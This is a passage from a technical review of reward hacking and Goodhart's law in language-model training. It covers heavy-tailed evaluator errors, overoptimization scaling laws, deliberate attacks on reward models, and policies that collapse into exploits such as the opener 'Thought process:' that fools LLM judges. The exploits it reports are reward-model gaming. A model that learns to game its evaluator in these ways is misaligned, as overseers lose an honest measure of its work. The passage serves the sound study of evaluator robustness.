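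| Useful but non-robust features | Strong between evaluators that learn similar things from similar data | Little, because the correlation is real |
| Superposition | Strong if the data lead networks to arrange features alike, weak otherwise | Uncertain; more room for features should help |

Transfer alone can't be used to distinguish non-robust features from superposition, since both can produce it. It is evidence against purely random errors, but for reward models that evidence is mixed. Reward models share a bias toward long answers and stock formats, yet deliberate attacks on one reward model transfer only weakly to others. Evaluators probably have both kinds of error, and different searches find them in different proportions.

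More data barely reduced the success of ordinary attacks in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, which is hard to explain if overfitting was the main cause. In the padding example, a million more ordinary answers would only confirm that the best prediction is $\ell/2$. The best prediction would change if the data included answers whose length depended less on their content. If the variance of padding rose from 1 to 9, the best prediction would fall to $\ell/10$, and padding would add a fifth as much to it.

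Liu and colleagues tried something like this by adding fewer than 160 of their flawed pairs to ordinary training data. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points on average on the types of flaw where the reward models had done worst. Editing the models directly raised it by more than 20 points. To do this, Liu and colleagues estimated which directions in a reward model's last layer distinguished the flawed answers it had scored too highly, then removed those directions from the score. Accuracy on other types of flaw changed little.

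If the removed directions carried real information, the edited models should be slightly worse at judging ordinary answers, much as adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.3% to 90.8%. The main tests would probably not detect such a loss, because they used pairs chosen to be difficult. A designer might accept this loss anyway, since an evaluator that is somewhat less accurate on ordinary answers could still be the better one to optimize.

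## How much true value is lost as optimization gets stronger

A reward model that slightly favours long answers may do no harm when it chooses between two drafts, but a lot of harm when another model is trained against it for thousands of steps. How much true value an optimizer loses, and how soon, depends mainly on how large the evaluator's biggest errors are and whether they tend to occur on bad options.

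### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a measure can break its connection with the goal. Garrabrant's earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates all four with basketball.

- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties probably isn't as good as the best player, who may be much shorter.
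- In extremal Goodhart, options with extreme scores differ from the ordinary ones where people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure directly doesn't raise the goal. Someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller makes this mistake. Padding an answer fails in the same way, as do many other non-robust features.
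- In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In the first, the evaluator has learned a simplified relationship that is accurate only near its data, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes. Wind speed, for example, depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

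Limits on what is feasible can also cause extremal failures, as in another example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*. For illustration, let the score $U$ and true value $V$ be normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. An option with a score of 3 then has an average true value of 2.4. But suppose only options with $U^2 + V^2 \le 25$ are feasible. An option with a score of 4.5 can have a true value of at most 2.2, and the only option with a score of 5 has a true value of 0. A light search raises both the score and the true value, but an extremely hard search selects the option with a score of 5.

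### When errors are normally distributed

Regressional Goodhart is usually much milder. Take the earlier case in which true value $V$ and error $X$ are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As with length and content in the padding example, true value makes up half the score on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

A plan with a score of 4 has an expected true value of only 2, but that rises to 2.5 for a plan with a score of 5, so the higher-scoring plan is still the better choice. The table shows what happens when a planner draws plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

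| Plans searched | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The shortfall and the true value both triple. With larger errors, a smaller share of the planner's score is true value, but harder search still never makes the expected result worse.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat and says to "just use Bayes!" In the example, that means halving every score. The halved scores are accurate on average, which corrects the planner's expectations, but the planner still chooses the same plan because halving doesn't change the ranking.

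### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions almost never produce extreme values, and the reassuring result depends on that. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Financial returns are a familiar example. As a worked case, we keep $V$ as before but let $X$ follow Student's $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This distribution has a similar hump in the middle, but the chance of an error above $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$.

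| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

Comparing two ways of reaching a score of 10 shows why. A plan could have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the first combination is about 72 billion times as likely as the second. With the heavy-tailed errors, the second is about 20,000 times as likely as the first. High scores are also much more common with the heavy-tailed errors. About one plan in a thousand scores above 10, and about one in a million scores above 100.

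The best of 1,000 plans therefore has an average true value of about 0.35, and the best of a million about 0.03. By then the planner picks nearly the same plan as an attacker who looks only for the largest error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses "the strong form of the law" for cases where, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Correcting the scores with Bayes now changes the choice, because a plan with a score of about 3.5 has a higher expected true value than one with a score of 100.

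Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that $X$ and $V$ are independent, that $V$ has a finite mean, that $X$ is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and that the tail of $V$ is lighter than the tail of $X$ by a sufficient margin. Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

When the error in a score has a heavier tail than true value, strong optimization selects options that are no better than random ones. The name for this, "catastrophic Goodhart", is slightly misleading because the selected options aren't worse than random either. If true value had the heavier tail, the highest scores would mostly reflect high true value.

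### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

A KL penalty can fail to keep an optimizer away from the evaluator's worst errors when the evaluator's scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores whose KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

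In the example above, about one output in a billion scores over 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15 points, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produced outputs scoring over a million once in 100,000 tries would raise the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. True value would barely change in either case.

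This proof holds even if error and true value are dependent, but it assumes that the score depends only on the finished output, which is normal for language models. It shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow in actual training, which might let true value grow too. They also prove that loosening the penalty raises true value without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit.

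To find out which case applies, they scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The best text from a gradient-guided attack scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. But the starting policy was so unlikely to write that text that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the starting policy by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02 points. The gibberish that beat GPT-5 shows that other reward models have much larger errors, but a starting policy would practically never write it.

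A different penalty might deal with some heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that can penalize making rare outputs common more heavily. The paper proves that limiting this divergence also limits the average score if the rewards have "sub-Weibull" tails, a class that includes some heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws like the one in the example.

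### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured how true value changes in practice, using their gold reward model in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of the 100,000 answer pairs that the gold model had labelled. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, scaled so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the scores had a variance of 1.

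They measured optimization by KL divergence. The earlier formula for best-of-$n$ sampling comes from a short calculation. Let $q$ be the fraction of the policy's outputs that score below a given output. For an ordinary sample, $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples it has density $nq^{n-1}$, so if there are no ties

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nq^{n-1} \log\left(nq^{n-1}\right) dq = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

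Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimization works against it. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit the data, and the second can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-$n$ formula passed a real test. They settled on it with data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 5.9 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

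Some calculus gives the location of the peak and the point where the whole gain has gone.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gold score is back to 0 | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

For best-of-$n$, the whole gain is lost at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples and the gain disappears at about 200 billion, which nobody would reach by accident. Overshooting is easier in reinforcement learning, where without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If both this growth and the reward curve continued, the gain would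 disappear at about 2.7 times the number of steps needed to reach the peak.

These curves average over many questions, and results for single questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest score from a very small proxy, out of 10, was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times that of "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34. The highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, slightly more than it gave the correct answer, so the gold model makes errors too.

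When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score leveled off sooner, but at any given KL divergence it was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model but made results worse with one trained to avoid overestimates. Both findings make sense if the penalty mainly stops the policy before it reaches the evaluator's large errors.

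### Why the gold score falls

If the errors were only regressional, with normal or small bounded noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. It fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of some other kind or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved. They expect that extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data, caused most of the fall and so accounts for most of the $\beta$ term. Regressional Goodhart shows up in $\alpha$, as the amount by which the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score. They expect causal Goodhart to look similar in their data, and they think their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy would deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can do this.

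Heavy-tailed errors could also explain a fall in true value, but Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they tested. They prefer the explanation that error and true value are not independent, so the options that an evaluator overrates most also tend to be bad. Their example shows that little dependence is needed to break the reassuring result. Let $V$ be standard normal, and let the evaluator make errors only on plans with $V$ between −1 and 1, where the errors are normal with standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet almost all of the very highest scores come from these mediocre plans, so no amount of search raises the expected true value above 1.

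This explanation fits extremal Goodhart well. A very long or oddly formatted answer is unlike the reward model's training data, so a large error is likely, and the answer is also probably not what the reader wanted.

True value doesn't always rise and then fall as optimization gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all options correctly, even though every score is wrong. The paper also cites an analysis in which true value can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

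### Larger evaluators and larger policies

As Gao and colleagues increased the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly, while $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. They interpret the fall in $\beta$ as a smooth improvement in robustness. A smaller $\beta$ makes the peak in gold score higher and later, but there is still a peak as long as $\beta$ is above zero. The result supports two recent summaries that sound opposed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) says that larger proxies give higher gold scores, while *Reward Under Attack* (2026) emphasizes that larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it.

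More training data helped too, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. (Retraining the evaluator as the policy changes also slows the decline, with diminishing gains, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).)

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started out better and gained less. If a planner is like an attacker, a more capable one should find the evaluator's flaws sooner, so this result is some evidence against the comparison, though it rests on only two sizes.

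### Measurements from 2026

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the best-of-$n$ experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and measures how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The peak gain grew very slowly with the number of comparisons $M$, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

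The paper derives this from a simple model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence. Up to a point, more search helps. Beyond it, the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best. Since $\log M$ only about doubles between 600 and 300,000, five hundred times as much data supports only about twice the KL divergence.

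In the model, an ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected true value given the data. Searching harder against such a proxy eventually stops helping but does no harm. Limited data alone would therefore only make the gold score level off. If the gold score falls, the proxy's highest scores must be worse estimates than the data allow.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026) studied evaluators that compare two stories in words instead of giving each a number. Some answered immediately, and others reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for, rated the policies trained against these evaluators on the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

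At every size, evaluators that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than those that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the evaluators that answered immediately reached a higher peak. Policies trained with the reasoning evaluators also fell further from their peaks by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. One policy fell from 803 to 501, so its final version would lose to its best earlier version about 85% of the time. It finished behind a policy trained with an evaluator that had received no training for the task.

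Accuracy was also a poor guide within a single training run. An early version of a reasoning evaluator, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss would hold up equally well under optimization. The evaluator results suggest that this pattern doesn't extend to different kinds of evaluator, or even to different stages of the same one.

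Policy size mattered more here than in the earlier study. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning evaluator, the two smallest policies were still near their best after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Larger policies may have found the evaluator's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues didn't establish why. With the evaluator that answered immediately, larger policies did better. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy also raised gold ratings over the tested range, so those runs may not have reached the point where optimization does harm.

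High gold ratings didn't always mean good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy had the same opening line. When a different model compared the two kinds of policy at their peaks, the policies trained with evaluators that answered immediately won only 42 of 80 comparisons. The gold model also answered immediately, so part of those evaluators' advantage may have come from preferences they shared with it.

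### Which variant an adversarial example resembles

Adversarial examples can involve adversarial Goodhart, as their name suggests, such as when an intruder fools a face-recognition system. But this variant describes who is optimizing and why, and such an agent can exploit any of the other three kinds of Goodhart failure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that an adversary may exploit extremal Goodhart in particular, because a few extreme cases are easier to manipulate than all cases.

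The altered panda is closest to extremal Goodhart. On ordinary photographs, high confidence usually means the classifier is right, but the attack moves the image in a direction where that relationship fails. Although the change is tiny, the image is "extreme" in the sense that it is unlike the inputs on which the relationship held. The points just off the line in the earlier example are extreme in the same sense.

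An overrated plan is like an adversarial example if the evaluator's score has stopped tracking true value at the point the search has reached, not merely if the score is too high. When true value and error are both normally distributed, the highest-scoring of a million plans has a very large error, but its true value averages 3.4, which is better than about 99.97% of plans.

Any noisy score makes optimized outputs look better than they are, so finding this gap is little evidence for the analogy. A developer would have to show that searching harder produces worse outputs than searching less. The falling gold scores are evidence of this, although in these experiments they came from another learned evaluator.

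## Deliberate attacks compared with errors found by ordinary optimization

Someone who deliberately attacks an evaluator has two advantages over an ordinary optimizer. An attacker with the evaluator's weights can follow its gradient, while best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning use only its scores. An attacker can also search for errors directly, while an ordinary optimizer searches for high scores and finds errors incidentally. Reinforcement learning largely makes up for the missing gradient, but the difference in aim strongly affects what each search finds.

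### A step along the gradient and a random step

Suppose an evaluator with $d$ inputs is linear, so that $U(x) = w \cdot x$, and an optimizer may move the input a distance $r$ in any direction. The best direction is the gradient, which is $w$ itself, and a step along it raises the score by $r\|w\|$. A step in a random direction changes the score by about

$$r\|w\| \cdot \frac{z}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The gradient step therefore moves the score about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as a typical random step, and half of all random steps lower it. With 10,000 inputs, the difference is a factor of 100.

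Trying many random steps and keeping the best one barely helps. The largest of 1,000 draws of $z$ averages 3.2, so the best of 1,000 random steps gains only about 3% as much as the gradient step. The best of a million gains 5% as much, and reaching 10% would take about $10^{23}$ tries.

This is why random noise rarely fools a classifier that a tiny deliberate change can fool. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the $\sqrt{d}$ result for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. They also showed that an attacker who can use only $m$ randomly chosen directions, but searches them thoroughly, needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the smallest one that works. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the change is only ten times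 as large, so a slightly guided search does far better than an unguided one.

Unlike these random steps, samples from a language model differ mostly in a few meaningful ways, such as length, tone and formatting. An evaluator's errors may well lie along those directions, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to best-of-$n$ sampling on text. It does show how an evaluator could withstand a lot of random variation and still fail immediately under a gradient attack.

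### Many small updates

Picking the best of 1,000 random steps discards most of the information in their scores. An optimizer can instead add up all the steps, each weighted by how much it raised or lowered the score. In the linear example, the part of the sum along the gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps $n$. The parts perpendicular to the gradient point in random directions and partly cancel, so their total grows only as $\sqrt{nd}$. If the optimizer scales the sum down to a step of length $r$, it gets a fraction $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$ of the gain from a step of the same length along the gradient.

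| Random steps tried ($d$ = 10,000) | Gain from keeping the best one | Gain from combining them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 71% |

Reinforcement learning combines its samples in a similar way. It weights each answer by how far its score was above or below average, uses the weighted answers to make one small change to the policy, and then samples new answers. Over many updates, the changes that raise the score add up, while the random ones tend to cancel.

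A simpler method, evolution strategies, shows that such a search can succeed despite a lot of random movement. It makes copies of a model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original's weights by the average of the noise, weighted by score. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, used just 30 copies at a time to train a language model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles. By their calculation, each update moved the model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. The model still improved steadily because most of those directions hardly affected its performance.

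For much of the training, all 30 copies did worse than the original model, yet updating it with their weighted average still improved it. It improved less when Dailey and colleagues moved it towards the best copy instead. The scores came from checking the puzzles, so these experiments show how a search can raise scores without a gradient, but not whether it would move towards an evaluator's errors.

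### Errors that training never reaches

A gradient attack can start from any input, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with language models as judges of mathematical answers. With a judge that accepted every answer written outside the required box, the policy began to exploit the error at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. In another run, a policy that the researchers had not seeded with any exploit produced only 5 answers of the relevant kinds in 76,800 samples and never learned the exploit.

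An exploit that the policy writes once in a million answers has about a 7% chance of appearing in 70,000 samples, but a deliberate attack could find it immediately.

But how often a policy exploits the evaluator at the start doesn't determine when exploitation will become dominant. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a policy that rarely exploits the evaluator at first may still discover an exploit and quickly come to use it more often. The same starting policy can also behave very differently if developers change the learning rate, the order of the training problems or the number of answers it samples.

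The choice of optimizer also affects whether training exploits flaws in a score. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer briefly, using either evolution strategies or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. The score depended only on how the answer's length compared with that of the shortest correct answer. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar scores without producing such strings, even with no KL penalty.

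Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO is more likely to find a bad symbol by chance because it makes a random choice at every token. Evolution strategies favour models whose slightly altered copies also score well, which may be harder to achieve with an exploit. They haven't confirmed this explanation, and the score was a fixed formula rather than a learned evaluator. Still, the result suggests that the errors found by optimization depend on the optimizer as well as the evaluator.

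### The same search with a different aim

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* comes close to isolating the effect of the attacker's aim. The researchers trained one policy to attack a reward model and another to score well on it. Both policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and were trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, without access to the reward model's gradient. Training an attacking policy took about as much compute as training an ordinary one.

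The attacking policy needed some way to tell bad answers from good ones, so the researchers gave it a second reward model. Call the target's score $U_1$ and the second model's score $U_2$. If the target scored an answer above its average for the starting policy's answers to that prompt, the attacker earned

$$U_1 - \lambda U_2$$

with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Answers that scored below the average earned less than any that scored above it.

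Split each score, as in the ensemble example, into true value $V$, a shared error $B$ and a separate error $E_1$ or $E_2$. The attacker's reward is then

$$(1-\lambda)(V + B) + E_1 - \lambda E_2$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker loses 9 points for every point of true value, while an ordinary optimizer gains one. The attacker therefore looks for bad answers that only the target overrates.

In the main comparison, a 70-billion-parameter gold model stood in for true value. Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeded if the target and the gold model ranked two answers in opposite order. This can happen by chance when the answers are nearly equal, so the researchers added a strict criterion. It required that the target score the answer above the starting policy's average and that the gold model score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. If the gold scores are normally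 distributed, only about 2.5% of the starting policy's answers score that low.

For comparison, they took an ordinary policy that did best after 50 steps of training and kept training it to step 150. They also tried a standard attack on text classifiers, which replaces words with synonyms.

| Method | Standard criterion, training prompts | Strict criterion, training prompts | Standard criterion, test prompts | Strict criterion, test prompts |
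|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to attack | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary policy trained three times too long | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |

The researchers sampled four answers to each prompt from the attacking policy and kept the one with the largest disagreement, which helped the attack somewhat. But the policy's objective clearly mattered too. When they gave the two reward models equal weight, so that true value cancelled out of the formula, the strict success rate on training prompts fell from 92.9% to 16.4%.

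The ordinary policy's answers were often still good. Many had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting, and they weren't necessarily worse than the starting policy's answers. This is strong evidence that a deliberate attack can greatly overstate the damage done by ordinary training against the same evaluator. However, the run lasted only 150 steps, and a longer one might have found many more errors.

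### What human judges made of the attacks

The researchers also attacked three leading public reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Four people compared the answers without knowing which method produced them. The table shows how often they disagreed with the reward model's preference.

| Reward model | Policy trained to attack | Ordinary policy trained too long |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
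| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

With 50 samples per method, most of these percentages have a standard error of 5 or 6 points, so the gap between the columns is much too large to be noise. (A language model was a less reliable judge. Llama 405B counted only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model as successes, where people counted 83%. The researchers think the attacks may have fooled the judge as well.)

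Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model could give a high score to an answer that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model rewarded answers without punctuation. These answers don't look like the usual results of training too long, which mostly remain meaningful text, as Zhang and colleagues also note in their gibberish study.

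The attacks transferred weakly at best. Some attacks on the Skywork model slightly affected the others, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models. The attacker lost reward whenever the second model also overrated an answer, so the method selected for errors that the models didn't share, much as Nakkiran's attack on image classifiers did. The weak transfer therefore doesn't show that reward models have few errors in common.

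The paper acknowledges that its method may miss bad answers that all the reward models overrate. But Eisenstein and colleagues found with their ensembles that ordinary training exploits such shared errors. An attack like this can therefore miss errors that training would exploit, even while it exposes many that training would never reach.

### A verifier that resisted attack and failed in training

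*Reward Under Attack* examines the opposite case in process reward models, which are verifiers that score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The researchers took flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and used gradients to choose up to 100 extra tokens to raise the verifier's score.

For Skywork-1.5B, a small verifier, the added tokens raised the average score of flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised its score for solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter version was much more resistant, with a rise from 0.29 to 0.35. The attack lowered another verifier's score, that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from 0.66 to 0.44.

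The researchers then used GRPO to train a policy with the Qwen verifier's score as its only reward. Within 100 steps the score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The way the Qwen verifier's step scores were combined helps explain both results. A solution's overall score was its lowest step score. A flawed solution with steps that score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.2 therefore gets 0.2, and adding text can raise that only if it also raises the score of the bad step. The attack could only insert tokens before the solution, so the bad step always stayed. The policy, however, could leave out every step that might contain a mistake, and an opening sentence that scores 0.99 on its own beats a correct solution with one step that scores 0.9.

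The verifier was correct in a narrow sense, since the sentence contains no mathematical error. The mistake was using "no step is wrong" as a measure of "the problem is solved". A search for tokens that disguise a wrong step would never have revealed this flaw, because the exploit contains no wrong step.

Training against Skywork-1.5B led to a different failure. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that scored above 0.8 on the training problems, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the verifier was rewarding, the researchers rephrased solutions the policy had written for new problems, without changing the mathematics.

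| Solutions to new problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Policy after training, as written | 0.641 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was too low for most of it to have come from better reasoning. When the researchers had earlier rephrased ordinary solutions, the score from the larger Skywork verifier fell by only 0.02 on average. A verifier's scores can depend very little on the wording of ordinary solutions and still rise with the particular wording that a model learns in training, though the two tests used verifiers of different sizes.

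These experiments were small. The gradient attack used eight solutions to choose the tokens and eight more to test them, with a single random seed. Before any attack, the Qwen verifier's scores averaged 0.66 on the first eight and 0.29 on the other eight, so averages over such small samples can vary a lot. The policy was also weak. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its score by solving them, and writing an empty sentence was an easier way to raise it.

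### Stronger policies and other judges

A stronger policy can improve for a while before it collapses. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a process reward model that performed well on standard tests. The mathematics model's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. Then, around step 270, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, and the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

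The reward model scored each step without access to later steps, so it gave a high score to a harmless remark even when no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. They largely avoided it by also rewarding correct final answers on about a tenth of the problems, which raised average accuracy to 53.3%. This suggests that the policy's weakness in the AIME experiment explains why it never improved, but not why it ended up with an empty answer.

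A similar collapse occurred in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a policy using a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge each response against a reference solution. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and came to consist only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately used what training had found to attack other judges. On a set of 6,000 questions from many subjects, "Thought process:" alone passed as a correct answer 67% of the time with the original judge, 73% with LLaMA3-70B and 29% with GPT-4o, but only 3% with GPT-o1 and less than 1% with Claude 4. It still transferred far better than the attacks from the policy rewarded for making two reward models disagree. We would expect this if ordinary training tends to exploit errors that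 evaluators share, though a handful of phrases is weak evidence for a general rule.

### What an attack can and can't rule out

These results make both high and low attack success rates hard to interpret. Let $A_{\text{attack}}$ be the inputs that an attack can produce and $A_{\text{opt}}$ the outputs that an optimizer can reach during training. A successful attack proves that the evaluator makes a large error somewhere in $A_{\text{attack}}$, but the optimizer may never reach that error. A failed attack is some evidence that errors in $A_{\text{attack}}$ are small or hard to find. However, the earlier bound on a planner's loss requires small errors throughout $A_{\text{opt}}$, and the Qwen verifier's worst error was in $A_{\text{opt}}$ but outside $A_{\text{attack}}$.

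Attacks are still useful for finding flaws to fix, but developers need a trial training run to learn whether an evaluator is safe to optimize against. *Reward Under Attack* recommends such a trial before anyone relies on a process reward model. The result applies only to the policy, settings and length of training that the trial covers. For example, Cheng and colleagues' model would have passed a trial that stopped at step 200.

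## What search over a learned value network does in Go

Programs that play the board game Go are real examples of planners that search against a learned value network. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. The rules determine the winner, so researchers can check the value network without human raters or a gold model.

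If a planner simply attacked its own evaluator, searching more positions would turn up more that its network overrates, and it would play worse.

### How the search uses the network

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, works in much the same way. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and a value that estimates who will win.

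The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. The search starts from the current position and walks down the tree. On the program's own turns, it follows the move $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, p(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(c)}$$

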